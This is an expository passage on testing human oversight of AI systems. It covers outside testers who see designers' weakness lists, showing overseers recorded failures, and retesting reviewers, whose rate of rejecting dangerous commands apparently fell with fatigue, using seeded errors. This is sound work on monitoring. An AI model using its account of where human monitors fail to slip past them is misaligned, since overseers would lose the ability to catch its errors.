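Separating designers from final testers is common sense, but it can waste what the designers know. A sensible compromise is for designers to list every weakness they know of and for outsiders to decide whether the system passes. The outsiders should run their first tests before reading the list, because otherwise they may test only for the weaknesses on it. They should also be free to question the designers afterwards, the kind of access Von Arx wants for assessors at OpenAI. No experiment has compared this arrangement with having designers do the final test themselves, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning and on examples like METR's reviews.

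Of the three remedies, only showing participants failures has direct experimental support, from Bahner and colleagues' small study of fault diagnosis. It also takes little extra work, because a design team already has a record of what went wrong during development. It is likely to help most with errors that resemble those on record, which builders are already good at recognizing. An outsider who studies the same record could gain much of the builder's knowledge.

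Retesting overseers matters because a good result in the first month may not last. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, people who had already answered many prompts rejected the dangerous command less often. A retest can reveal such a decline, but whoever runs the system still has to respond, perhaps by giving overseers shorter shifts or fewer outputs to review.

Small teams can retest too, but they need months to collect enough results. If six overseers each review four seeded errors a month, they will review 96 in four months. That is roughly enough to notice a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 50%, if their results are close to independent. The team should also start a new test after any major update, since the update may have fixed the faults the builders know about and introduced others they don't.
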